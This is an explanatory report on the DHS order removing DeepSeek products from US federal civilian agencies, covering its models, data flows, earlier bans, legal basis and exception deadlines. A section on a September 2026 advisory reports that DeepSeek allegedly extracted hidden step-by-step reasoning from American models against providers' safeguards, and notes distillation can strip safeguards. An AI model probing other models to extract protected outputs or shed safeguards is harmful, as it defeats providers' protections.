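# The US ban on DeepSeek in federal civilian agencies and China's response, October–November 2026

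## DeepSeek and the ways its models reach users

On 19 October 2026 the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) made public an order against DeepSeek, a Chinese artificial intelligence company. Exclusion and Removal Order #2026-01, dated 24 July, bars federal civilian agencies from buying DeepSeek's products. It also requires them to remove any they already use, including other companies' products that rely on DeepSeek's technology. American businesses and individuals may still use DeepSeek, according to The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026). China's Foreign and Commerce Ministries objected to the order on 20 October.

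Much of the dispute depends on what "using DeepSeek" means. The company runs a chatbot on servers in China, so a question an official types into it is sent there. It also gives its models away as files, which anyone with enough hardware can run without DeepSeek knowing. In that case, the question goes to whatever hardware is running the model.

### The company and its models

DeepSeek's full name is Hangzhou DeepSeek Artificial Intelligence Co., Ltd., after the eastern Chinese city where it is based. Liang Wenfeng, who came to AI from quantitative investing, founded it in May 2023, according to a fact sheet from U.S. Army Special Operations Command. In the January 2025 terms for its developer platform, DeepSeek (2025) named a Beijing sister company as joint owner. DeepSeek's *DSeek Open Platform Terms of Service* (2026), in force since 29 April, lists only the Hangzhou company. The change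 probably makes little difference to the ban, since the DHS order also covers the company's affiliates.

DeepSeek makes large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. It became widely known abroad in January 2025, when it launched a phone app and, five days later, a reasoning model called R1. Low prices explain much of its spread since then. Model makers charge by the token, a chunk of text usually a little shorter than an English word. TechNode (2026), a news site covering Chinese technology, lists September 2026 off-peak rates for DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash model of 1 yuan (roughly 15 US cents) per million tokens of fresh input and 4 yuan per million tokens of output, with peak rates double that. The quality of DeepSeek's models has also kept up reasonably well. *DeepSeek Pushes the Frontier Again*, an August 2026 article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that V4.1-Flash's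 predecessor overtook DeepSeek's larger flagship on independent tests, at a fraction of the cost of proprietary models of similar ability.

The other reason is that DeepSeek's models are open-weight, which means the company publishes their weights, or parameters. These are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them and the software to run them has the model. DeepSeek posts its weights on two sites for sharing models, the American Hugging Face and the Chinese ModelScope. On Hugging Face, it offers its October model under the MIT licence, which allows anyone to use, alter and sell the work. *DeepSeek fires back at U.S.federal agency ban* (Chan, 2026), a report with the Associated Press, describes the models as widely available in the United States and mostly free. Once someone has downloaded a copy, DeepSeek ordinarily cannot switch it off or see what it is used for.

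Four models matter for autumn 2026. The dates come from DeepSeek's *Change Log* (2026).

| Model | Release | Position in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| V4-Flash | Preview 24 April, official version 31 July | Off DeepSeek's own service since 10 September; other hosts had copies |
| V4-Pro | Preview 24 April, full release 13 August | Still available to developers |
| V4.1-Flash | 10 September | Gave way to the October version on DeepSeek's own service |
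| V4.1-Flash-1017 | 17 October | Current on the app, the website and the programming interface |

V4.1-Flash has 552 billion parameters but uses only 8 billion for each token it reads and 16 billion for each token it writes (DeepSeek, 2026), which is a large part of why it is cheap to run. The October version has the same design but new weights. In DeepSeek's own tests, the model's score rose from 31.2 to 42.3 on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of work at a computer's command line, and from 36.8 to 42.6 on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions.

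DeepSeek decides which model answers requests sent to its own service. It told developers that from 14 September it would pass every V4-Pro request to V4.1-Flash, then dropped the plan, citing user demand. A developer who asks the service for "deepseek-flash" gets the newest Flash model, so on 17 October the model changed in every product that used that name, with no change to the product's code. A downloaded copy stays the same until its owner replaces it. An agency drawing up an inventory would therefore have to find out where each model runs as well as which model it is.

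### Four routes to the same model

A hypothetical analyst at the Department of Agriculture pastes a draft corn harvest estimate, which traders would pay to see early, into a chat window and asks for a one-page version for the Secretary. No public disclosure shows that any federal agency was using DeepSeek operationally before the order, according to ChinaTechNews' *Beijing Hits Back After U.S. Orders Federal Agencies to Ban Chinese AI* (2026).

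If the analyst is using DeepSeek's own app or website, the draft goes to DeepSeek. Under its privacy policy, DeepSeek (2026) collects, processes and stores users' data in China, with the Hangzhou company in charge of it. An analysis published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, describes this as mainly direct collection. The user gives the data straight to the Chinese company, whereas in a typical data-transfer dispute a local company gathers it first and then sends it abroad. Along with the corn estimate, DeepSeek receives the analyst's internet address and device identifiers. The company can read the text, and its contractors and sister companies can process it. DeepSeek also reserves the right to pass data to law enforcement and other public authorities when it believes in good faith that it needs to. Under the terms of use that DeepSeek (2026) updated in March, the analyst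 can turn off a setting called "Improve the model for everyone" so that the text isn't used to improve the service, but the text still goes to China.

The second route runs through DeepSeek's programming interface, or API, which lets other companies' software send text to the model and get an answer back. Say a contractor has sold the department a summarising tool that works this way. The draft travels from the analyst's screen to the contractor's server, and from there to DeepSeek's servers in China, so both companies can read it. DeepSeek sees the contractor's account and not the analyst's, though a draft headed "Department of Agriculture" would reveal its source. The analyst may not know that DeepSeek is involved, and an agency that searched its computers for the DeepSeek app would find nothing. Developers need DeepSeek's permission to use its name or logo. DeepSeek's privacy policy does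 not cover the people who use a developer's product, and the developer is responsible for telling them about DeepSeek's involvement. Under the January 2025 version of the developer terms, Chinese law governs the contract and any lawsuit goes to a court with jurisdiction over the Hangzhou company's registered office.

On the third route, the contractor gets its answers from an American company that has downloaded the weights and runs them on its own machines. The chipmaker NVIDIA (2026) has offered V4-Flash this way since August, as a trial service under its own terms. The contractor and NVIDIA can both read the corn estimate, within any limits their contracts set, and an American court can order either to produce it. DeepSeek gets no copy, because the weights are a file that the host can load and run without contacting Hangzhou. The tool looks the same to the analyst. An American host may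 still use servers abroad. NVIDIA lists the deployment geography of its version as "Global", so a department that wanted its text to stay in the country would have to get that promise in the contract.

Finally, the department could run the weights itself. DeepSeek's page on Hugging Face gives the commands, and the sample request there goes to "localhost", a name that refers to the computer sending the request. vLLM's *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash*, a guide to running the model with the open-source program vLLM, lists both the September and the October weights and recommends the October ones. Most of the parameters take up about half a byte each, so the whole file is around 300 gigabytes, and the department would need a server with several high-end graphics processors rather than the analyst's laptop. The draft then stays in the building, and only the department's own staff can read it.

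That applies to a model running on its own, but people usually connect it to other software, some of which may send data to outside servers. On 17 October DeepSeek (2026) opened its search engine to developers as a separate service, at $0.75 per thousand calls. If the department's technicians connected their local copy to it, the model might look up last year's corn figures, and DeepSeek would receive the search terms even though the draft stayed within the department.

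The concern that Chinese authorities could read what American officials type therefore applies mainly to the first two routes. It applies little to the other two, unless a connected tool leaks data. The model's behaviour, including any flaw or bias from training, carries over to all four routes. DHS also raised the possibility of such flaws, but this is a different kind of risk and would require different evidence to establish.

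### Civilian agencies and national security systems

A May 2021 executive order on cybersecurity defined federal civilian agencies as all executive-branch agencies except the Defense Department and the agencies of the intelligence community, such as the CIA. Congress and the courts are also excluded because they are not in the executive branch. The group includes Treasury, Justice, State and Agriculture.

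ChinaTechNews reports, without giving a source, that the order covers 102 agencies. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the part of DHS that helps protect these agencies' networks, publishes the authoritative list. Until someone checks the figure against that list, 102 is best treated as a press count.

The law behind the order, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA), separates civilian, military and intelligence bodies. Under it an interagency body, the Federal Acquisition Security Council, recommends that the government stop buying a supplier's products or remove them. According to a legal commentary on Mondaq, three officials can then act: the Secretary of Homeland Security for civilian agencies, the Secretary of Defense for defence systems and the Director of National Intelligence for intelligence systems. A single order can therefore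 be narrow. In 2025 the Director of National Intelligence's office used the same law against Acronis, a Swiss maker of backup software. The law firm Morgan Lewis (2025) describes that order as covering contracts with the intelligence community and systems that hold sensitive compartmented information, a category of closely restricted intelligence material. The order did not affect ordinary office computers at the Department of Agriculture.

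The DeepSeek order applies to federal civilian agencies but exempts their national security systems and their systems for compartmented information, according to *DHS Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI From Their Systems* (2026), an account of the published notice by the news site Bot Mutiny. Federal law defines national security systems as those used for intelligence work, codes, weapons or the command of troops, and those that hold classified information. The definition excludes systems for routine administration, such as payroll.

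The order therefore covers only part of some departments. The State Department is a civilian agency, but its classified network is a national security system. The order would apply to a diplomat who used DeepSeek on an ordinary office computer, but not to one who used it on the classified network or to an Army officer who used it at the Pentagon. These exclusions do not imply approval of DeepSeek. Congress had passed a separate law in December 2025 aimed at its use in intelligence agencies' national security systems.

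### Dates, July to December 2026

- 24 July: DHS dates the order but does not publish it.
- 31 July: DeepSeek releases the official version of V4-Flash to developers.
- 13 August: DeepSeek gives V4-Pro its full release.
- 8 September: the National Security Agency, CISA and the FBI accuse DeepSeek and five other Chinese companies of large-scale distillation, meaning training their models on the outputs of American ones.
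- 10 September: DeepSeek releases V4.1-Flash and cuts its prices.
- Week of 12 October: Beijing proposes restrictions on exports of certain advanced AI models, as Chan reports.
- 17 October: DeepSeek releases V4.1-Flash-1017.
- 19 October: DHS files its notice of the order, which becomes public; EconoTimes' *DHS Order Extends DeepSeek Restrictions to Third-Party Products* (2026) gives the filing date.
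- 20 October: the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, prints the notice and the order; China's Foreign and Commerce Ministries object.
- 13 November: DeepSeek opens its app's web search, file reading and related functions to developers.
- Mid-November: the date set in October for Presidents Trump and Xi to meet at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, with AI expected on the agenda.
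- Late November: Beijing reportedly threatens "necessary measures" again.

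## Restrictions on DeepSeek before the order, January 2025 to September 2026

American officials had been restricting DeepSeek piecemeal for eighteen months before DHS acted, through network blocks, staff emails, governors' orders and two sections of a defence law. Most of these measures applied to DeepSeek's own app and website. Only one, a provision on the Defense Department that Congress passed in December 2025, clearly covered DeepSeek's models wherever they ran.

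### The Pentagon and Congress, January 2025

Military personnel began downloading an early release of DeepSeek's code onto their workstations in autumn 2024. Security teams raised no concern because they didn't see a clear connection to China, according to *Pentagon workers used DeepSeek's chatbot for days before block* (2025), a Bloomberg report in The Star. When the chatbot became popular in January 2025, Defense Department employees connected work computers to DeepSeek's servers in China for at least two days. The Defense Information Systems Agency, which is responsible for the Pentagon's networks, moved to block the website late on 28 January. The next day, some employees saw a "Website Blocked" notice citing operational reasons, while others could still reach the site. This account comes from two unnamed people, and the agency did not comment, so it is unclear what formal basis the block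 had beyond the agency's control of the network.

The block also did not cover Ask Sage, a software platform authorised by the Defense Department. Thousands of the department's personnel were using DeepSeek through it. Ask Sage's founder, Nicolas Chaillan, said the platform did not connect them directly to Chinese servers. This arrangement resembles the Agriculture example in which an American company hosts the model.

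Each of the armed services set its own policy. CNBC reported that the Navy prohibited any use of DeepSeek in late January because of security and ethical concerns about the model's origin and use. A Navy spokesperson, Lieutenant Commander Lauren Chatmas, made the ban sound more routine, saying that the Navy already had guidance against using open-source AI for official work and that recent internal correspondence about that guidance had mentioned DeepSeek. The Air Force had no rule on DeepSeek, only a general one against putting sensitive information into commercial AI tools without approval. Army guidance from June 2024 discouraged commands from banning generative AI outright.

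Congressional officials also warned their staff about DeepSeek. Brovko's *The Pentagon and the US Congress prohibit their personnel from using DeepSeek*, which relays reporting by Axios and Bloomberg, calls this a prohibition in its headline. But its text describes only a strong warning that DeepSeek was still under review and was not authorised for official use.

### States and the Commerce Department, February and March 2025

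On 10 February Governor Kathy Hochul of New York barred downloads of DeepSeek on state-managed devices and networks, as NY1 (2025) reported. The directive relied on the state's existing policy on acceptable uses of AI, according to Audacy's *'SERIOUS CONCERNS': Hochul issues ban on DeepSeek AI for NY gov devices*.

The ban applied to equipment that the state's central technology office managed. In a memo to its campuses, the State University of New York (SUNY) acknowledged that the ban did not formally cover its devices but said it was bringing its non-research uses into line. The University at Buffalo went further, prohibiting staff, faculty and students from downloading or opening DeepSeek on university devices or networks, according to *DeepSeek AI SUNY & state ban* (Zamer, 2026).

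Virginia followed on 11 February, when the Office of the Governor of Virginia (2025) announced Executive Order 46 in *Governor Glenn Youngkin Bans DeepSeek AI on State Devices and State-Run Networks*. *EO 46* gave state employees and contractors until the next day to delete any DeepSeek application from government-issued devices. It also barred everyone from downloading or using those applications over the state's wireless networks. The order applied directly to the executive branch and left other parts of state government to comply in whatever way suited their technology.

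That latitude affected how James Madison University, a public university in Virginia, applied the order. Its chief information officer told staff to uninstall DeepSeek and extended the rule to personal devices on the university's networks. But *Executive Order Bans the Use of DeepSeek* (Bryan, 2025) treated students as exempt and left the networks open for them. That is hard to reconcile with the rule that "no person" may use DeepSeek over state wireless.

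On 10 March North Dakota blocked access to DeepSeek from state-issued devices after a risk assessment by NDIT, the state's technology agency. Tennessee had taken similar steps by 21 March, according to The Conference Board's *State and Federal Governments Move to Ban DeepSeek on Government Devices* (2025).

The clearest early ban in a federal civilian department came from Commerce, where several bureaus told staff in early 2025 not to use DeepSeek on government equipment, as Freifeld reported for Reuters in *US Commerce department bureaus ban China's DeepSeek on government devices, sources say* (2025). In one mass email, staff were told that access was "broadly prohibited" and that they should not download, view or open any DeepSeek application or website. The stated purpose was to protect the department's information systems. Reuters could not determine how far similar bans extended across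 the government, and the department did not comment.

These device bans mostly covered what an IT office can detect, such as an installed app or a visit to a known web address, so they could easily miss a contractor's tool built on DeepSeek. They also largely did not cover purchasing, which the DHS order addresses first.

### Restrictions abroad

Other governments also restricted DeepSeek in early 2025, some of them faster. South Korea's foreign, trade and defence ministries blocked it on government computers in February, citing data collection and possible leaks, according to The Korea Times. Taiwan's digital ministry told government agencies on 31 January not to use it. On 4 February Australia's Department of Home Affairs ordered it removed from federal government systems and devices, a step the United States took for its civilian agencies more than seventeen months later. Italy's data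 protection authority acted against the company itself, ordering DeepSeek on 30 January to stop processing Italian users' data, which protected the general public as well as officials.

### The bills for a government-wide ban

In February 2025 Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Darin LaHood, both on the House intelligence committee, introduced a bill to ban DeepSeek on government devices across all agencies. On 3 March they wrote to state governors urging them to act. Freifeld reported that a coalition of 21 state attorneys general urged Congress to pass legislation.

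The Senate bill S. 765, *A bill to prohibit the use of DeepSeek by the executive agencies*, would have given the director of the White House budget office 60 days to write standards requiring agencies to remove DeepSeek from their information technology, according to Congress Docket's summary. The bill required the director to consult the heads of CISA, the Defense Department, the intelligence community and the government's main purchasing agency. It also required exceptions for law enforcement, national security and security researchers, and any agency using an exception had to document how it would limit the risk.

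The bill defined its target as the DeepSeek application, or a successor application or service from High-Flyer, the stock-trading firm behind DeepSeek, or a company High-Flyer owns. This definition fits DeepSeek's chatbot well but fits poorly when an American company hosts its own copy of the weights, because that company then provides the service. Even if S. 765 had passed, it would probably have covered less than the DHS order, which names third-party products.

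Neither bill had become law by December 2025, and the DHS order would have been largely redundant if either had passed since. A narrower proposal, a ban for intelligence agencies, got further. It appeared in Section 405 of a House intelligence bill, H.R. 5167, and Congress later enacted a provision with the same heading.

### The December 2025 law: Sections 1532 and 6604

That provision became part of U.S. Congress' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025), the annual defence policy act, which became law on 18 December 2025 as Public Law 119-60. The act has two sections on DeepSeek, one restricting it on intelligence systems and a broader one on the Defense Department. Some accounts of the DHS order, including Bot Mutiny's, mention only the restriction on intelligence systems.

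Section 1532 gave the Secretary of Defense 30 days, until 17 January 2026, to require the "exclusion and removal" of "covered artificial intelligence" from the department's systems and devices. The text, which AGORA reproduces as *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532*, defines the term as any AI that DeepSeek developed, or any successor to it. The definition also covers AI from High-Flyer, from entities that High-Flyer owns, funds or supports, and from companies in which it holds at least a 20 percent stake.

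The definition depends on who developed the AI, regardless of whose server it runs on. It therefore covers a copy of V4-Flash on a Pentagon machine and one that a company like Ask Sage hosts for the department. Because the section includes the word "successor", it also covers DeepSeek's later releases, including the model of 17 October, without a new law.

A separate clause bars contractors from using covered AI to perform a Defense Department contract. It took effect by the same deadline and, unlike the rule for the department's own systems, did not require an instruction from the Secretary. Under this clause, a shipbuilder could not use DeepSeek to write software for a Navy contract but could still use it to plan a commercial ferry.

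The Secretary can waive either prohibition case by case for:

- scientifically valid research;
- evaluation, training, testing or other analysis needed for national security;
- counterterrorism, counterintelligence and other operational military activities;
- mission-critical functions.

A waiver also obliges the Secretary to take whatever steps the Secretary considers necessary to reduce the risk.

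Section 1532 is much weaker on other Chinese AI than some summaries suggest. It required the Secretary only to "consider" guidance against companies that are based in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, appear on certain US government lists, or are subject to those countries' ownership or influence. Any guidance would cover only AI that the Secretary had found to pose a national security risk. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) nevertheless describes the section as prohibiting systems from those four countries. *AI Supply Chain and Security*, by the law firm Freshfields, also defines covered AI to include AI from any company based in them. Under the statute's wording, a Pentagon office could still use Alibaba's Qwen models unless the Secretary chose to act or another rule prevented it.

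Section 6604 requires the Director of National Intelligence to write standards for removing DeepSeek from the intelligence community's systems, although its heading calls it a prohibition. The first version was due within 60 days, by 16 February 2026. According to the text in AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 6604*, the standards apply to national security systems operated by intelligence agencies, or by contractors or others on their behalf. They must include exceptions for national security purposes and research, with rules for limiting the risk when someone uses an exception.

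This section applies to "the DeepSeek application or any successor application or service", which is close to the wording of S. 765. That plainly covers the chatbot, but it is debatable whether downloaded weights count as an application. Congress used clearer language in Section 1532 of the same act. Neither section requires officials to publish the resulting guidance, so outsiders may not be able to tell how officials resolved the question.

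Section 6604 applied to parts of a few civilian departments, because the intelligence community includes DHS's Office of Intelligence and Analysis and the intelligence directorate of the FBI, which is part of the Justice Department. DHS's intelligence analysts were therefore subject to a rule on their classified systems, while their colleagues elsewhere in the department were not. Neither section covered the ordinary office systems of a department like Agriculture.

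### The distillation advisory of September 2026

The US government's other complaint about DeepSeek is that it copies American models. This dispute reached a critical point after DHS dated its order but before it made the order public.

Early in 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic said that Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, had carried out large-scale distillation of their models. On 23 April, Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reported that the White House had repeated the accusation. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, warned that distillation could also remove a model's safeguards. The next day, the State Department told its posts around the world to raise the matter with foreign governments, according to a cable cited in Dawn's *US State Department orders global warning about alleged AI theft by DeepSeek* (2026).

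On 8 September the National Security Agency, CISA and the FBI issued a joint advisory, AA26-251A. The agencies accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting, between them, billions of tokens over millions of exchanges with American models since at least late 2024. The models include versions of Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok. *US Agencies Warn Chinese AI Firms Are Extracting Advanced AI Models*, published by Security Affairs, quotes the agencies' description of distillation as "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy.

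SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the agencies discuss DeepSeek at the greatest length. They say it ran an organised campaign that contributed to training its V3 and R1 models. They also say DeepSeek prompted American models to explain their reasoning step by step, which the providers had tried to prevent. A model trained on such text can learn how to work through a problem as well as the answer.

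The list of targets includes Claude 3.7, GPT-5 and Grok 4, which all came out after the original V3 and R1, so their outputs could have gone only into later versions of V3 and R1 or into something else. The list also includes variants of GPT-4, some of which are old enough to have contributed to the originals.

The agencies also say that DeepSeek's well-known figure of $5.6 million for the cost of training V3 is misleading, because it leaves out the true cost of data that DeepSeek acquired through distillation. The objection may well be right, but SecureWorld points out that the agencies drew on DeepSeek's own technical report and did not produce an independent estimate of the cost.

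The agencies say the companies acted "likely with Chinese government awareness", meaning that Beijing probably knew what they were doing, not that it directed them. SecureWorld found no direct evidence of state coordination in the advisory. Liu Chang, a spokesman for the Chinese embassy, dismissed the allegations as a deliberate attack on China's AI development, The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, citing Bloomberg. None of the six companies responded to requests for comment.

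The advisory did not bar anyone from using DeepSeek. In it, the agencies recommend that American AI companies share intelligence, watch for suspicious accounts and quietly give suspected distillers worse answers. The advisory also played no part in the stated case for the DHS order. As Bot Mutiny notes, the order does not cite it. The order could hardly have done so, since it is dated 24 July, more than six weeks before the advisory. The advisory addresses distillation, which takes something from American AI companies, while the order mainly concerns what might happen to government data and systems when officials use DeepSeek.

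### What was already barred on 23 July 2026

The table shows the restrictions in place on the day before the date of the DHS order. Its entries for the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies are based on the assumption that officials did what the December law required.

| Who | Already barred | Not barred by these measures |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Department | Any AI that DeepSeek developed, on the department's systems and devices | Use under a waiver; other Chinese AI, unless the Secretary had acted against it |
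| Defense contractors | Use of DeepSeek's AI to perform a Defense Department contract | Use in their other business |
| Intelligence agencies | The DeepSeek application and its successors, on national security systems | Use under an exception; possibly downloaded weights |
| Commerce Department bureaus that had notified staff | DeepSeek's apps and websites, on government devices | Buying products built on DeepSeek |
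| Other federal civilian agencies | Nothing across the government, though an agency could set its own rules | Buying DeepSeek's products; keeping those already in use; using third-party products built on DeepSeek |
| State agencies in New York, Virginia, Tennessee and North Dakota | DeepSeek's app or access to it, on state devices | Varied by state; some public universities were outside the formal bans |
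| American businesses and individuals | Nothing | Use of the app, the programming interface and the weights |

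## What the DHS order requires

Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin's order, dated 24 July 2026, formally closed the gap for ordinary civilian systems, but the public could not read it until October. BNN Bloomberg's *U.S. banning Chinese AI DeepSeek from government agency IT systems* (2026), a Reuters report, was online by mid-morning in Washington on 19 October, the day before the order's official printing.

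The printed version, Federal Register document 2026-21447, consists of a notice and the order itself, which is an appendix to the notice. The notice, signed by DHS General Counsel James H. Percival II, announces the order and cites its legal authority. According to the notice, DHS acted "following review of the Federal Acquisition Security Council Recommendation and affiliated evidence". The order sets out the agencies' duties. Mullin issued it with a copy to Russell Vought, who heads the White House budget office, according to Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026), which quotes both texts.

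### From recommendation to court

FASCSA grew out of a 2017 directive in which DHS barred agencies from using products from Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus company. Congress then set up a standing procedure for such cases. A commentary on Mondaq by the law firm Mayer Brown describes the procedure roughly as follows.

1. The Federal Acquisition Security Council investigates a supplier and recommends exclusion, removal or both. It does not publish the recommendation.
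2. The Council notifies the affected parties, who have 30 days to reply unless they get an extension. They can argue that the Council should withdraw or change the recommendation. The Council and the officials who receive it may take those arguments into account but have discretion over whether to do so.
3. Once the reply period is over, the official responsible for the systems in question, here the Secretary of Homeland Security, can adopt the recommendation, modify it or decline it.
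4. The government publishes any order that results. An affected party then has 60 days from notice of the order to appeal to the US Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit, in Washington.

If officials followed this procedure, DeepSeek learned of the recommendation by about 24 June, some four months before the order became public. The notice contains no statement from the company, so it doesn't show whether DeepSeek responded within its 30 days. Outsiders also can't tell whether Mullin adopted the Council's recommendation unchanged.

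DeepSeek's deadline for going to court is 60 days after DHS notified it of the order. If that happened on 24 July, the deadline was 22 September. If the October printing served as the notice, it is 19 December. The company would also have to persuade the D.C. Circuit, which, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech*, relied on a broad reading of FASCSA when it backed the Defense Department's removal of Anthropic, the American maker of Claude, from its supply chain. That case involved a different department and a domestic company, so it doesn't decide a DeepSeek appeal, but the ruling is discouraging for the company.

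An order applies to contracts through the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's purchasing rulebook. Since December 2023, agencies have had to include clauses on FASCSA orders in their solicitations and contracts, according to National Law Review. DHS procurement guidance lists the prohibition on violating an order under section 40.202(e) of the rulebook and the instructions for carrying one out under section 40.204-1.

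A recommendation can also have effects outside federal purchasing. The Federal Communications Commission keeps a "Covered List" of communications equipment and services that it regards as security threats, and it must by law act on a "specific determination" by the Council. The statute does not define that term, but Mayer Brown thinks the Commission would probably count a recommendation as one. It is less clear whether a language model is a communications service at all, though the DHS order does not depend on this.

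### The first FASCSA order, against Acronis

Nobody used the procedure for years before the first order, which was issued against Acronis in 2025. Within the intelligence community, that order applied to Acronis, its parent and its affiliates, and to everything they sold, with no end date, according to Morgan Lewis' *FASC Issues First FASCSA Exclusion Order* (2025).

| | Acronis order | DeepSeek order |
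|---|---|---|
| Issued by | Director of National Intelligence | Secretary of Homeland Security |
| Applies to | Intelligence agencies and compartmented information systems | Federal civilian agencies, except national security and compartmented information systems |
| Date on the order | 11 July 2025 (active date) | 24 July 2026 (original release date) |
| Made public | 15 September 2025 | 19 October 2026 |
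| Days between | 66 | 87 |
| Published reasons | None | A summary of risks |

Sources disagree slightly on when the Acronis order became public. National Law Review gives 18 September, but the copy of the SAM.gov entry in Crowell & Moring's *Off the Supply Chain* shows that the entry was created on 15 September. SAM.gov is the government's contracting website. On 18 September, the General Services Administration, the government's main purchasing agency, told contractors about the order. It had already removed Acronis from GSA Advantage, an online store where agencies buy supplies.

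DHS published a footnoted summary of the risks it saw in DeepSeek, covering the company's data collection, Chinese law and possible flaws in the software. The summary gives outsiders something to check, although the Council's recommendation and some of the evidence behind it may still be unpublished. The Acronis order, by contrast, gave the public no findings. It referred readers with the right access to a dashboard on a classified network, and Mayer Brown suggests that the reasons for the order may be classified.

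### Exclusion and removal

Agencies must exclude DeepSeek, its affiliates and their products from procurement "immediately after issuance of this Order". DHS specifies that this includes online marketplaces, agencies' lists of approved products and lists of equipment for service providers. Buyers therefore can't rely on a DeepSeek listing that predates the order.

Agencies must remove DeepSeek's products, those of its affiliates, and third-party products built on its technology. The ban on purchases has limited effect because DeepSeek gives its models away. An employee who downloads the weights from Hugging Face or signs up for the free chatbot hasn't bought anything. The removal requirement matters more in these cases because it covers products on an agency's systems, however they got there.

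Bot Mutiny describes these two commands but no separate rule against use. That makes little difference for an installed app or a downloaded model, since an agency can't run software it has removed. It is less clear what an agency would "remove" when an employee opens DeepSeek's website in a browser. The sensible reading is that the agency should block the site, as many had done long before.

The order also sets no deadline for removal other than "immediately". An IT office can uninstall an app across a department in a day, but replacing a contractor's summarising tool could mean finding another supplier and moving the work over. Senate bill S. 765 would have given the White House budget office 60 days just to write the standards for removal. DHS set no intermediate deadlines, such as a date for finishing an inventory.

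DHS seems to have expected some delay, because the order includes advice for the period before an agency has fully removed DeepSeek. Agencies "are encouraged", but not required, to monitor traffic entering and leaving their networks, to add logging and controls against data leaving without permission, and to flag unusual activity.

The advice would also work better for some uses than for others. An agency's network logs can show that an employee connected to DeepSeek's own app, but not where a contractor's server sends a draft after receiving it, so the agency would have to ask the contractor. A copy of the model running in the agency's own building may generate no outside traffic, so the agency would have to search its own servers to find it.

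### The systems left out

The order's exemptions for national security systems and systems for compartmented information broadly follow FASCSA's division of powers. The December 2025 law already restricted DeepSeek on some of the exempt systems, namely those within the intelligence community, according to AGORA's summary of Section 6604.

However, neither the DHS order nor either of the DeepSeek sections of the December law appears to cover a classified network that a civilian department such as State runs for its own work. The practical risk is probably small, because classified networks are normally cut off from the public internet, which rules out DeepSeek's own service, and their managers control what software goes on them. Someone could in principle load a copy of the model's weights, though, and another rule would have to prohibit that.

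### Asking CISA for an exception

An agency that wants to keep a DeepSeek product can ask for an exception. It must apply in writing "within 60 days of the issuance of this Order" and give a "compelling justification". DHS offers two examples: the order's effect on the agency's ability to carry out mission-critical functions, and the national interest. The request must also describe any alternative safeguards. CISA approves or rejects it in writing.

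Under the removal command, agencies must remove the products immediately "or seek an Exception". This most naturally means that an agency that has applied in time may keep the product while CISA considers the request. Bot Mutiny mentions no deadline for CISA's decision and no requirement to publish it, so CISA could grant an exception without the public knowing.

Research is the most likely ground for a request. The December 2025 law names it as a ground for a waiver. DHS's two examples do not include it, but an agency could presumably argue that studying a Chinese model serves the national interest. In March 2025 the Department of Energy's chief information officer barred DeepSeek from the department's equipment but allowed conditional exceptions for AI research at the national laboratories, according to FedScoop's *Federal workers rarely seek DeepSeek, but it’s happened*. Such an exception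 would not satisfy the DHS order, so Energy would also need CISA's approval for any system the order covers.

The 60 days run from the date the order was issued, even for an agency that discovers DeepSeek in one of its products much later. If the Department of Agriculture learned in January 2027 that a contractor's tool had been sending text to DeepSeek, the 60 days would already have passed, however they are counted. The order, as Bot Mutiny describes it, has no procedure for late requests, so the department would have to remove the tool at once or persuade CISA to consider a request it has no stated duty to accept.

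### Whether the order began in July or October

The deadline for exceptions depends on which day counts as "issuance", and Bot Mutiny points out that the notice does not explain how to count. Counted from 24 July, the window closed on 22 September, four weeks before the Federal Register printed the order. Counted from publication on 20 October, it closes on 19 December. As of 5 December, the window therefore either had two weeks left or had been closed for more than two months.

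The order's text suggests that it was issued in July. Its cover gives 24 July as the "original release date", as EconoTimes notes, and releasing an order is hard to distinguish from issuing it. *DHS Discloses July Order Stripping DeepSeek AI from Federal Civilian IT Systems* (Nagle, 2026), published on the legal site Just Security, also dates the order to July. The Acronis order supports this date too, because it became active 66 days before it appeared on SAM.gov, so a FASCSA order can evidently take effect before the public sees it.

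A practical argument for counting the 60 days from October is that an agency can't request an exception to an order it hasn't received. If DHS sent the order to every civilian agency in July, they had the full 60 days, and the October printing only informed everyone else. If DHS held it back, a deadline counted from July would have passed before most agencies knew about it. The copy to Vought suggests that at least one office outside DHS had the order early, but the copy line doesn't show when it was sent, and the published accounts don't establish when other agencies received theirs.

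The exclusion, the removal and the 60-day period all run from "issuance", so an agency that counts the 60 days from 20 October would have to use that date for the other two as well. In that case, nothing in the order stopped agencies from buying DeepSeek's products during the summer. If issuance instead means 24 July, any agency that still had a DeepSeek product in October, and had not asked for an exception, was already nearly three months late. CISA could resolve this by publishing the closing date.

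DHS filed the DeepSeek order notice on 19 October, 87 days after its listed release date of 24 July, according to EconoTimes' *DHS Files DeepSeek Order Notice 87 Days After Its Listed Release Date* (2026). Bot Mutiny's account of the two texts contains no explanation from DHS for the delay.

### What federal agencies were using

It is uncertain how much there was to remove. The most detailed evidence comes from FedScoop, which covers government technology and asked agencies about DeepSeek in mid-2025, around a year before the order. It found a single attempt to open DeepSeek at a civilian agency, made since that January by someone at the Department of Agriculture and blocked by the department's software.

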